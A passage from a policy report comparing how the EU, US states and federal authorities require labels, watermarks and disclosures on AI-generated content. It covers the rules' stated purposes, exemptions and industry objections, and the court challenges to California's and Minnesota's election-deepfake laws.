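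In all three cases the Commission asked whether somebody could be misled. It reasoned differently about chatbots. A provider may leave out the notice if it is obvious that people are talking to a machine, but the Commission reads this exception narrowly because it removes people's protection and their "right to be informed". The Commission therefore seems to have an unofficial ranking, in which preventing deception comes first for published content and informing people matters more in conversations. However, the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

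### What each duty is for

The notice required by Article 50(1) tells people that they are talking to an AI system, and is separate from the labels on content. According to the European Commission, it should help them make informed decisions, adjust their trust and avoid relying too heavily on the system. One notice at the start is usually enough, but the Commission expects periodic reminders from AI companions, from systems that give financial or health advice, and in situations where users may be in distress. A user who has read the first notice already knows that the companion is a machine, so the reminders make most sense as a protection against manipulation and emotional dependence. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* gives some reason to doubt that a notice can provide this protection. AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings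 or negotiating contracts, must also disclose whom they are acting for. This serves accountability and makes impersonation harder.

Article 50(2) requires providers to put a machine-readable mark in the images, sound, video and text that their systems generate. They must also provide a means of detection whose results people can read. Both must be effective, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible" (ai-act-law.eu, *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*).

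The law also says that people must receive the information by the time of their first exposure, but they cannot see the mark that Article 50(2) requires. The European Commission therefore defines first exposure as the moment when a person wants to check the content and opens the detector. Article 50(2) alone does not inform anyone who scrolls past a fake without suspecting it. The mark is more useful to people who check content for a living, and the Commission lists researchers, journalists, civil society groups, platforms, public authorities and copyright holders among its beneficiaries. Fraud prevention also depends most on this marking duty, which covers free and open-source systems too.

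Article 50(4) requires deployers to add a visible label to deepfakes. They cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark, because the audience would need a tool to read it. The definition covers content that falsely appears "authentic or truthful", so truthful content can still be a deepfake if it falsely appears authentic. One of the European Commission's examples is a video in which a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulates employees on the year's results. The results may be real, and the executive may have approved every word, but the video is a deepfake because the executive never made the speech. The company's intentions are irrelevant. The reason for labelling this video is almost entirely user awareness, since the label tells employees what they are looking at but prevents no false belief about the results.

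Other deepfakes are closer to ordinary deception, such as a video of a speech by someone who resembles a politician, or a generated picture that makes a product look better than it is. For the product picture, the label adds to consumer law, which already prohibits misleading advertising with or without AI.

The same article covers AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, such as a storm warning on a weather service's social media page or a summary of a town council's decision. The rule does not cover novels or a chatbot's answers to a single user. This focus on matters of public interest suggests the concern with truthful news, and the exception for edited text makes that concern even clearer.

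### Who does not have to label

A newspaper may publish an AI-written article without a label if somebody holds editorial responsibility for it and either a person has reviewed it or an editor has controlled its content. The European Commission requires the review to include fact-checking, so correcting the grammar isn't enough. If AI makes a substantive change after the editor has approved the text, the exception no longer applies. The publisher must also make public who is responsible and how to reach them.

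This exception fits a concern with false news, because it replaces a warning that nobody has checked the facts with a person who has checked them and can be held to account. It would make little sense if the main aim were to let readers know what they are reading, since they may be just as curious about how an edited AI article was produced as an unedited one. The exception applies only to text. A newspaper that clones its presenters' voices for a podcast has to say so even if an editor has checked every sentence. EU law therefore protects an interest in authenticity as well as accuracy for voices and faces.

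The reasons for the rule on art are less clear. The 2021 proposal made an exception to the deepfake duty for freedom of expression, whereas the final Act requires a lighter disclosure. In *Recital 134*, legislators wrote that this disclosure should not spoil the display or enjoyment of a work, such as a film with a digital replica of a dead actor. The work must be evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional, so the audience should already know that the events are invented, but they may not know whether the actor performed the scene. Perhaps the negotiators thought that audiences deserved to know this, or perhaps they feared that hoaxers would avoid disclosure by calling their work satire. The word "evidently" suggests that the second concern had some influence.

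The exemption for private individuals considerably weakens the claims about elections and misinformation. A private supporter of a candidate can post a fake recording of an opponent the night before a vote without the AI Act requiring any disclosure. The provider of the voice generator must still mark the file as AI-generated, so a platform or fact-checker can look for that mark.

According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the exemption for personal, non-professional use does not cover activities from which people regularly earn money, so many influencers must label their deepfakes. Read literally, this would also require habitual scammers to label the voices they clone, though nobody can seriously expect them to comply.

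Another exception puts the needs of the police first and has little to do with audiences. Where a law authorises it for fighting crime, authorities may use an undercover AI agent, or publish an AI-written terrorism warning that no human has reviewed, without disclosing the use of AI. This is allowed even though a mistake in an unreviewed warning could cause harm.

### Platforms and political advertisers

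The AI Act does not require platforms that only distribute other people's content to label it, so the European Commission can urge them to preserve marks and labels but cannot fine them under that Act if they don't. The Digital Services Act separately requires the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess the systemic risks of their services, including risks to elections and public debate, and to take reasonable measures against those risks. Article 35 of that Act lists possible measures, including marking deepfakes prominently.

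This provision is broader than the AI Act because it covers convincing fakes made with any tool. A video edited by hand to make a minister appear drunk can mislead voters as well as an AI-made one, so the Digital Services Act better fits the concern about elections. The provision is also less strict, because a platform could instead slow the spread of a video or work with fact-checkers rather than mark it.

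Labels can protect an election in the EU only if the generator marks the recording, the mark survives, and the platform looks for the mark and decides to label the recording. The AI Act makes marking compulsory and sets requirements for the mark's durability. Whether platforms look for marks and add labels depends on how each company assesses its own risks and how closely the Commission supervises it. China, by contrast, requires platforms to check the metadata of every file and tell the public what they find.

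Political advertising has its own law, Regulation (EU) 2024/900, most of which has applied since October 2025. A paid political advertisement must carry a notice that identifies it as one, names the sponsor and gives access to details about spending and targeting. Voters can then see who is paying to persuade them, whether or not the advertisement was made with AI. A party that makes a deepfake of a rival and pays to show it would need both this notice and the AI label. Neither is required when a private supporter makes the same video and posts it without payment.

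### What applies now

The duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, except that older systems need not add the marks until 2 December. Deepfakes from before August need no label, but AI text written before August needs one if it is published later.

The extra time came from amendments in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The same amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI, such as systems that select job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Legislators delayed the high-risk rules by 16 months but the marking duty by only four, and only for older systems. They may have thought labels were more urgent or easier.

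The amendments also ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban has been in force since 2 December and covers systems built for the purpose and those without reasonable safeguards. In *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which reproduces the legislators' reasons, the legislators describe the non-consensual images as sexual violence and refer to dignity, autonomy and lasting psychological harm, but not to deception.

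#### A voluntary code with some pressure behind it

Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which was finalised in June 2026. The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, encouraged them to sign by 22 July (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026). The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, approved the code as adequate (Faegre Drinker, 2026), and several major AI providers have signed it (Cooley, *EU AI Act*, 2026). The code includes a set of common icons. These would not help a machine or an investigator, so they are a small sign that the Commission wants ordinary viewers to recognise a label at a glance.

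Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) points out that adhering to the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The European Commission expects companies that do not sign to compare their own measures with the code, and warns them that they may receive more requests for information. Authorities may reduce a fine for a company that has kept to the code.

National authorities do most of the enforcement. The AI Office handles systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models and systems integrated into the largest platforms and search engines. Anyone may complain to an authority about a missing label. No fine under Article 50 appears to have become public by early December 2026, which is unsurprising after four months. The EU therefore does not yet have a record of whom the authorities punish and for what, which is the most useful evidence about China's reasons. The first cases will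 help show what authorities see as the law's purpose, for example by whether they start with unlabelled company avatars or with voice-cloning services whose marks don't work.

### Objections to the EU's case

#### The definition may cover too much

Some Samsung phones automatically replace the moon in a photograph with an improved version. Google's Best Take feature swaps faces between shots so that everyone in a group photo is smiling. Meding and Sorge (2024), in *What constitutes a Deep Fake?*, used these examples to ask where ordinary photo processing ends and a deepfake begins.

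According to the European Commission's guidelines, sharpening a picture, reducing noise or removing red eyes requires no mark, but replacing a face does. Photos made with Best Take therefore seem to need a mark, even though every face belongs to the right person. Whether moon photos need one is less clear, because sharpening the picture is standard editing, but drawing craters the lens never captured adds something new. A family doesn't have to put a visible label on its holiday photos in either case, because it is not a deployer.

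The uncertainty is more serious for businesses. The Commission wants them to consider the resemblance, the message, the context and the expectations of the likely audience, including children and old people if they may see the content. This flexibility leaves many harmless uses outside the definition, such as an invented background behind a real car in an advertisement, but a cautious company will label whenever it is in doubt. In connection with chatbot notices, the Commission warns of "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring notices that appear everywhere. If avatars of chief executives and fake speeches by politicians carry the same icon, viewers may stop noticing it. The broad definition, which helps make users aware of AI content, would then weaken their protection against deception.

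#### Artists and satirists

Wiggin, a law firm, argues that simulated reality is the essence of creative work and that the disclosure rules suit it poorly. The European Commission has partly addressed this concern. Ordinary special effects and background scenes usually don't count as deepfakes, since cinema audiences expect them, and evident fiction needs only the lighter disclosure. The rules still cover fully generated actors and the digital de-ageing of real ones.

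A labelling rule requires speakers to say something they might prefer not to say. Supporters can reply that the rule removes no content from circulation and does not apply to private individuals, so the burden falls mainly on organisations. I think this answer is fair for advertisers and broadcasters but weaker for professional satirists.

Some satire works because the viewer needs a moment to see the joke. But the Commission does not allow the lighter disclosure for content whose nature is unclear or ambiguous, so subtler satire is more likely to need the full label, which gives the joke away.

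#### People who want to deceive will not comply

Labuz (2023) argued that even a ban on deepfakes would not work completely, because most of them are meant to deceive people and to get around legal and technical safeguards. That claim about most deepfakes is questionable now that the Commission's definition includes product pictures and company avatars, but the argument still seems right for the fakes that do the most harm.

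People who want to deceive may not label their fakes, so the EU also requires providers of AI generators to add a machine-readable mark to the output. This should work against a careless hoaxer who uses a well-known generator and posts the file unchanged. It does much less against someone who removes the mark or uses a generator that never added one. Honest labelling by others could even help that person, because viewers may assume that unlabelled content is authentic.

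This objection weakens the EU's arguments about fraud and elections more than its argument about user awareness. Preventing fraud and protecting elections depend on enforcing the rules against people with strong motives to evade them, while user awareness depends mostly on advertisers, broadcasters and employers, which an authority can identify and fine.

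## Why do American states require labels, and what has Washington done?

The United States has no national counterpart to the EU's Article 50. Most American rules on AI labels are state laws, and legislators passed them for different purposes. Laws on political deepfakes are meant to protect voters. California's AI Transparency Act is meant to help consumers check where a picture, video or recording came from. New York's advertising rule requires advertisers to tell viewers when a person on the screen is AI-generated, and is also meant to protect the work of real actors.

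### Political deepfakes

California and Texas started the trend in 2019, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. Texas made it a crime to create and distribute a deepfake video shortly before an election with the aim of injuring a candidate or influencing the result. California instead allowed deceptive recordings of candidates if they carried a notice disclosing the manipulation.

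Most later states followed California. When 20 states had such laws, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, counted 18 that relied on disclosure. The other two were Texas and Minnesota, where a label is no defence. Only five states had a law before 2024, according to *25 States Enact Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*, from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* puts the total at 31 as of July 2026, although courts have blocked some of these laws.

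State laws on political deepfakes usually require a disclaimer, and many apply only during a set period near an election, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. This time limit fits the fear, described in Public Citizen's *Tracker*, that a deepfake will be released days or hours before the vote, when nobody has time to debunk it. California currently requires political committees to use the disclaimer "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence".

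The popularity of labels among states is weak evidence that they protect voters, because legislators had other reasons to choose them. Adam Kuckuk of NCSL says that one big challenge is to stop AI from deceiving voters without violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and that states have generally preferred disclosure to prohibition. Campaigns are also used to disclosures, since many advertisements already have to name who paid for them.

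Campaigns are more likely than anonymous hoaxers to comply with a disclaimer rule. Axios' *Half of U.S. states seek to crack down on AI in elections* (2024) describes a 2023 advertisement in which a political committee backing Ron DeSantis, then a Republican presidential candidate, used AI to imitate Donald Trump's voice and attack him. A committee with a name and a treasurer is easy to identify and has reason to avoid fines. The people behind an anonymous fake, such as the January 2024 robocalls in New Hampshire that imitated President Biden, have much less reason to add a disclaimer. In 2024 California tried to reach such fakes with two broader laws, one covering people who distribute deceptive election material and the other covering large platforms, but courts have blocked both.

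### California's AI Transparency Act

Senator Josh Becker's bill, SB 942, became California's AI Transparency Act in September 2024. That April, Senate Judiciary Committee staff described the harms it was meant to address in an analysis for the California Legislature: deepfakes that blackmail or shame people, election misinformation and impersonation for fraud. They also raised the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as a deepfake. They quoted the EU's Recital 133 at length, so some of California's reasons came directly from the EU. California's law later influenced the EU as well. The chairs of the group that drafted the marking rules in the EU's code of practice credited the law with "an instrumental role", according to *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from Becker's office.

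In June 2024, staff of the California Assembly's privacy committee listed sexual deepfakes, scams and election disinformation, in that order, in an analysis for the Legislature. Sexual deepfakes help explain why the debate was urgent, but they explain the labels less well, because California relied on other laws to deal with them. On the day he signed SB 942, Governor Gavin Newsom also signed a law making it a crime to create and distribute such images in order to cause serious distress, and another requiring platforms to block reported images while they investigate (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs bills to crack down on sexually explicit deepfakes* (2024)).

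The Assembly staff planned three steps. AI companies would label artificial content "fake", makers of cameras and other recorders would label their content "real", and social media platforms would display both labels. SB 942 was the first step. The words "fake" and "real" overstate what these labels can show, and the law more carefully refers only to where content came from.

#### What the industry answered

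Four business groups opposed the bill: TechNet, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the California Chamber of Commerce. They argued that the technology was immature and that companies could not comply with a duty to watermark text because no program could do it. They also cited researchers at the University of Maryland who had broken every available watermarking method and inserted fake watermarks into images.

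The fake watermarks are the more serious problem for a law that is supposed to build trust. Assembly staff explained that somebody could make one simply by feeding a genuine video into an AI system that returns it unchanged except for a watermark. A politician caught on camera could then cite the watermark as proof that AI made the video, so the law would have strengthened the liar's dividend.

Becker replied that watermarks would not prevent all abuse but would give "a measure of protection". Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group that otherwise liked the bill, objected to the detection tools. One of the largest such tools had judged parts of the US Constitution highly likely to be AI-generated. Assembly staff answered that the bill required something easier, because each company only had to recognise the output of its own system and could keep a record of everything the system had produced.

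The opponents got much of what they wanted. The March 2024 version of the bill covered text, set up a state register of AI companies and required a visible label. The final Act left out text and the register, and let users choose whether to include the visible label. The bill had no opposition by the time it was signed, according to the Office of Senator Josh Becker's *Governor Signs Landmark AI Transparency Bill, Empowering Consumers to Identify AI-Generated Content*.

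#### How the 2024 Act worked

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024) applied to any company whose generative AI system had more than a million monthly visitors or users and was open to the public in California. For the picture of the flooded railway station, the Act would have worked like this:

1. The company offers the user a visible label that clearly identifies the picture as AI-generated. The user may decline it.
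2. Whatever the user decides, the company puts a hidden mark in the file with its own name, the name and version of the system, the time and date, and a unique identifier. The mark must be extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as that is technically feasible.
3. Somebody who doubts the picture uploads it to the company's free detection tool, which reports what the mark contains but no personal information about the user.
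4. If the company has licensed its system to another firm and learns that this firm has disabled the marks, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours.

A company that broke these rules owed $5,000 per violation, and each day counted as a new violation. Only the state's attorney general and city or county lawyers could sue for the penalty. The rules placed no duties on the private user who posted the flood picture.

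#### Platforms and cameras join in 2025

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) added the other two steps of the plan. It placed duties on large platforms, websites that offer AI models for download, and makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders. It also moved the start of the whole Act from January to August 2026 to match the EU's timetable, according to the National Law Review. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), a project of the campaign group Common Cause, sponsored the bill. Late amendments removed several of the bill's duties for platforms and device makers, according to a floor analysis for the California Legislature.

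The duty on download sites makes it harder for a scammer to download a model that adds no marks and run it at home. From January 2027, a site may not knowingly offer such a model in California, though sites elsewhere and copies that people have already downloaded will remain available.

#### The visible label disappears in 2026

The first duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, as Morgan Lewis reported, but the legislature soon rewrote them in SB 1000, which took effect on 30 September 2026. The bill's text (CalMatters, 2026) removes the threshold of a million users, so every company that produces a generative AI system open to the public in California must now add a hidden mark. The law also no longer requires anyone to offer a visible label.

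In a June 2026 analysis for the California Legislature, Becker argued that visible labels imply "that unlabeled content is authentic and labeled content is suspect", whether or not either is true. The legislature gave up a visible label because of this problem, known as implied authenticity. TechNet welcomed the change and called visible labels "unfeasible". CITED objected that they remain the easiest way for consumers to see quickly where content came from.

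CITED is right about ease, but the lost option offered little protection against deception, because users who wanted to deceive could decline it. The change matters more for user awareness. Until platforms display the marks, a Californian who sees the flood picture online has to suspect it, download it and upload it to a checking tool. The tool only has to recognise the output of one company's system, so the viewer may also have to guess which generator made the picture. A company may send people to a shared tool run by someone else, which would help if many companies chose the same one.

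| Duty in California | Who has it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden mark in images, video and sound | Every company with a public generative AI system | In force |
| Free tool for checking the mark | The same companies | In force |
| Offer of a visible label | Companies with over a million monthly users | Repealed on 30 September |
| Detecting provenance data and showing it to users | Platforms with over two million monthly users | Starts 1 January 2027 |
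| Not knowingly offering AI models that add no mark | Websites that offer models for download | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Hidden mark by default | Makers of new cameras, phones and recorders | Starts 1 January 2028 |

The platform duty will restore a notice that viewers can see. Under Assembly Bill 2713, also enacted on 30 September and available from CalMatters (2026), a platform must show clearly whether the data attached to a picture identify it as AI-made or as taken by a camera. It may not knowingly remove those data. But it may ignore data that don't follow a widely adopted standard, and it need not look for other signs of AI, so an unmarked fake will appear without a notice.

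SB 1000 also ended the exemption for films, television and streaming and kept it only for video games, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains. One new exemption covers assistive technology, such as voice software for people who cannot speak. Disability Rights California, an advocacy group, had warned that an AI mark would present these people's own words as synthetic and might reveal that they had a disability. The exemption lasts until 2029, and a company can owe $50,000 a day for claiming it falsely.

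#### Does the law fit its reasons?

SB 1000's official findings list misinformation about public health, election integrity, fraud and extortion. Because it was an urgent law, California's constitution also required it to be necessary for the "public peace, health, or safety", but that is standard wording and has little in common with China's concern for social stability.

Removing the user threshold suits the aim of preventing fraud, because a scammer can choose an obscure voice cloner as easily as a famous one. Excluding text is harder to square with that aim, since Becker's office mentions phishing among the scams that make the Act necessary, and much phishing is written. The exclusion also puts persuasive chatbots and AI-written news outside the Act. The industry's technical objection probably explains the exclusion, which is therefore better evidence of what was feasible than of the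 Act's purpose.

The privacy rules are clearer evidence that the legislature did not design the system for tracing people. China requires a provider to keep logs when it supplies a copy without a visible label, but California's Act requires no logs of who made what. The checking tool may show personal information only if the person concerned has expressly agreed. The identifier in the file could still help an investigator if the company kept records. Becker says the goal is to give people better information "so they can decide for themselves who and what to trust". The Act mostly fits that goal, apart from the missing visible label.

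### Advertisements with actors who don't exist

New York's law on synthetic performers has been in force since June 2026. A synthetic performer is a digital figure, made with AI or other software, that appears to be a human performer but is not recognisable as any real one. Anyone who produces an advertisement knowing that it contains such a figure must disclose this conspicuously. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The law exempts audio advertisements, the use of AI only to translate a real performer's speech, and advertisements for films, games and similar works in which the synthetic performer also appears.

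The actors' union SAG-AFTRA backed the law, and Governor Kathy Hochul presented it as a protection for consumers and for the film industry. Disclosure does serve consumers in some cases. If a woman in an advertisement recommends a skin cream, viewers may think the cream worked on a real person's skin. But viewers already know that an actor in a car advertisement is pretending, so learning that the actor is synthetic does not correct any false belief about the car.

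The law makes more sense as a protection for actors. It doesn't stop a company from replacing them, but it makes the replacement public, and some companies may decide that hiring a person is better for their image. The law covers only figures that resemble no identifiable performer, which supports this reading, since it isn't protecting any particular person's face or voice. Its exemptions limit the protection, and voice actors in radio advertisements get none. Protecting jobs is not among the main reasons for labels in China or the EU.

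California passed its own version in September 2026, again with the union's support (Law360's *Calif. AI Law Requires Ads To Disclose 'Synthetic Performers'*). The advertising industry opposed the law, arguing that it "places severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech" (MediaPost's *Gov. Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads*, 2026).

### What Washington planned and dropped

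Federal policy began in July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, promised the Biden administration that they would develop watermarks or provenance data for AI-made sound and pictures. The marks would identify the service but did not have to identify the user.

In an executive order of October 2023, President Biden told the Department of Commerce to identify standards and techniques for authenticating content, tracking its provenance, and labelling and detecting synthetic material. Guidance for federal agencies was to follow, partly so that the public could recognise genuine government communications. The order did not require private companies to label anything. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is part of the department, published its report on these techniques in November 2024. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his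 first day back in office, before it had led to any general system of labels.

Two federal regulators considered the use of AI in political advertising in 2024. The Federal Communications Commission proposed that radio and television stations ask buyers whether a political advertisement contained AI-generated content and, if it did, announce this on air. Brendan Carr, a Republican commissioner, objected that the same advertisement would carry a notice on television but not online, where the commission had no such power. Carr became chairman in January 2025, and the proposal has not become a rule. The Federal Election Commission declined to write new rules and stated that the existing ban on fraudulently speaking in another candidate's name applies whatever the technology. In June 2026 federal law still did not regulate AI imitations in political advertisements, according to *AI Restrictions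 in Political Ads* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

Washington has since spent more effort on limiting state laws than on replacing them. In 2025 House Republicans proposed a ten-year halt to the enforcement of many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Department of Commerce to list burdensome state laws, including any that force AI companies to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment. A labelling law could fit that description if a court agreed that it violated the amendment. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and California widened its Act nine months later.

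Members of Congress have introduced labelling bills since at least 2023, when Senators Brian Schatz, a Democrat, and John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed an AI Labeling Act. It never passed, but California's SB 942, which was largely modelled on it, became law. The COPIED Act, which senators from both parties reintroduced in 2025, would have federal standards-setters develop ways to mark content and would require AI companies to let users attach provenance data. It would also restrict the use of marked work to train AI without permission, so it is partly a bill about paying journalists and artists. Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

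### The reasons for not legislating

#### Innovation

Trump's order presents state regulation as a burden on companies, especially start-ups, and a threat to American leadership in AI. Labelling rules cost companies less than many other AI rules do, but they still cost something. Since September a two-person company in California has had the same basic duty as Google, and it could owe at least $150,000 if it leaves out the mark for 30 days. But it can use somebody else's checking tool and need only do what is technically feasible. The argument is a better case for easier rules for small companies than for no rule at all.

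#### Existing fraud law

The election commission argued that deception is already illegal, with or without AI. This is persuasive for scams, because someone who clones a voice to steal money has already committed fraud and is unlikely to worry about a further penalty for a missing label. It is less persuasive for elections. The ban the commission cited covers candidates, their agents, and people who fraudulently claim to act for a candidate when raising money, so it often does not apply to a private hoaxer. Punishment also comes after the vote, too late to warn voters.

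#### A single national standard

In 2024 the four business groups asked California to wait for the federal standards that Biden's order had promised, but the order was revoked seven months after the June hearing. The groups still had a valid concern about the cost of 50 different rules. Political campaigns now face some of that cost, because required wordings and time limits differ across 31 states. The problem is smaller for hidden marks, because California requires them to work with widely recognised industry standards, so a company can use one format everywhere. Public Citizen wants Congress to leave the states free to act for as long as it passes no law of its own. A national rule that replaced state laws with a working standard would address the companies' complaint, but one that only cancelled the state laws would leave voters and consumers with no required label.

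## Which of these reasons do American courts accept?

States can require AI labels without a federal law, but the people and companies affected can ask a court to strike the rules down. They usually argue that the rules violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it, so the government must justify a mandatory label even if the label is accurate.

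Judges consider how important the state's claimed aim is and how much speech the law burdens to achieve it. They can strike down a law that covers too much even if its aim is important, and they can uphold one with a modest aim if it requires very little. How strictly they review a law depends mostly on the kind of speech involved.

### What a state has to prove

Strict scrutiny is the hardest test, and few laws pass it. Courts apply it to laws that single out speech for its subject or message, and to many laws that compel noncommercial speech. The government must prove that it has a compelling interest, meaning an aim of the highest importance, and that no measure less restrictive of speech would achieve that aim.

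The Supreme Court set a much easier test in Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe him no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Court let Ohio require him to disclose this because the information was factual and uncontroversial and concerned the terms of his own service. A disclosure rule of this kind only has to be reasonably related to preventing deception, and it must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome.

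In United States v. Alvarez (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime to lie about holding a military medal. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a Californian water board, had broken it by falsely saying at a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor. Under the lead opinion, a statement does not lose First Amendment protection merely because it is false. Governments may still punish fraud and defamation, where a lie causes someone to lose money or damages their reputation. The opinion's preferred remedy for other lies was for people to answer them, helped in this case by a public database of medal holders.

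These rules favour fraud prevention over the other reasons for AI labels, but it is less clear whether courts would accept user awareness as a reason. In 1996 a federal appeals court in New York sided with dairy producers against a Vermont rule that required labels on milk from cows treated with a growth hormone. It held that consumer curiosity alone could not justify compelling even an accurate statement. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld country-of-origin labels on meat, although the government did not argue that shoppers were being deceived. An AI label resembles both kinds of label because it describes how content was made rather than any fault in it.

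Public order, protection from manipulation and traceability would be hard to defend as reasons for requiring labels on political speech. A state may punish people for inciting imminent lawless action, but a general fear that a false picture will cause unrest falls well short of that standard. In Sorrell v. IMS Health (2011), the Supreme Court held that a state may not burden speech because it finds the speech too persuasive. In McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission (1995), it ruled for a woman whom Ohio had fined for handing out unsigned leaflets about a school tax. A label that named the author of a political picture would meet the same objection, though one that named only the software would be easier to defend.

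### The Kamala Harris parody

On 26 July 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name "Mr Reagan", posted a fake campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris. An AI imitation of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls had labelled the video as a parody. Elon Musk reposted it on X, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California said it should be illegal.

Newsom signed two bills on political deepfakes on 17 September. Kohls sued minutes later, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page from his lawyers. X, the video platform Rumble and the satirical website The Babylon Bee later sued too. Judge John Mendez ruled against both laws in August 2025, for quite different reasons.

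#### AB 2839 and free speech

AB 2839 prohibited people from distributing realistic election deepfakes that were reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances, or to undermine confidence in an election's outcome. Satirists could publish such fakes if they added a notice that the video had been manipulated for satire or parody. The notice had to stay on screen throughout the video and be at least as large as any other text in it.

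In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge Mendez of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections from political deepfakes. He cited the fake Biden robocalls in New Hampshire and evidence from the state's expert that deepfakes can affect voters' behaviour and trust. He ruled against California because of how it had tried to protect elections.

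The law discriminated by viewpoint because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not those that helped one. California compared it to laws against fraud and defamation, but it required no proof that a video had deceived or injured anyone. Any recipient could sue, even over a repost. Mendez also found the wording too vague. An AI video of a candidate calling for open borders might please some voters and repel others, so it would be unclear whether the video harmed the candidate's chances. At the hearing, the state's lawyer would not say whether the Harris video broke the law.

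California argued that courts should review the satire notice as leniently as they review disclosures about campaign money. Mendez disagreed because satire is creative expression, and he wrote that a mandatory disclaimer on parody "would kill the joke". He also found the notice far too big. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had already blocked a San Francisco health warning that would have covered 20% of an advertisement, and California's notice could fill the whole screen.

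The state then offered to give up the size requirement and keep the notice. Mendez answered that, under that change, the law would require labels from satirists but not from people who seriously meant to deceive.

His order protects only the people and companies that sued, so AB 2839 is still law. But the state would probably lose again if it enforced the law against another satirist.

#### AB 2655 and Section 230

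AB 2655 required platforms with at least a million Californian users to remove some election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report, label others, and answer each report within 36 hours.

Mendez's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) rejected this law under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, a federal law that prevents states from holding online services liable as the publishers of what their users post. The order did not decide whether AB 2655 violated the First Amendment. Removing a post is something a publisher does, and in Mendez's view so is labelling one, because adding a label is similar to editing the post and changes how it appears.

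Under this reasoning a state's purpose hardly matters. The state could not make a platform label a user's post even if the label would prevent a great deal of fraud. Neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment stops platforms from choosing to add labels. YouTube's copy of the Harris video carries the notice "altered or synthetic content", according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* (2026).

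California appealed in September 2025. X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) sets out the state's arguments and the company's replies. California says that platforms exercise no editorial judgement under AB 2655, because the law tells them what to remove or label. X replies that somebody still has to decide whether each video fits the definition, and that Section 230 prevents laws from taking editorial decisions away from platforms. California also says that the law imposes only a duty to obey a statute, which is different from a publisher's duty. X replies, convincingly, that every statute creates a duty to obey it, so the argument would leave Section 230 with very little effect.

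The other plaintiffs want the Ninth Circuit to strike down AB 2655 on free speech grounds as well. Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026) points out that platforms would have to know what each of at least 866 candidates in the 2026 elections had really said or done. This is a serious practical objection to making platforms label false content, though it wouldn't apply to labels that only disclose the use of AI.

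The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled on the AB 2655 appeal by early December 2026. California has agreed not to enforce the law against online services until the court rules, according to a court filing from Alliance Defending Freedom (2025). The appeal briefs concern only that law, so Mendez's ruling on AB 2839 seems to stand.

### Minnesota's ban survives for now

Minnesota bans certain political deepfakes, whether or not they are labelled, within 90 days of a party's nominating convention and during the voting period, according to FindLaw. The ban is still in force, but for procedural reasons.

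Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state representative, sued in September 2024. In February 2026 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the ban while the case continued. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) explains that Franson waited 16 months after the law passed to ask for an injunction, and the judges thought this undercut her claim of urgency.

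X brought a separate case. In 2025 the trial court paused X's constitutional claims until the Kohls appeal was over but allowed its Section 230 claim to proceed (Internet Cases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case*, 2025). In December 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino rejected that claim, holding that X lacked standing, the legal right to bring it, because the company had not shown that it ever distributed deepfakes with the intent to injure a candidate or influence an election (MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*). That ruling is the last entry in Law360's list of reports on the case, *X Corp. v. Ellison* (2025).

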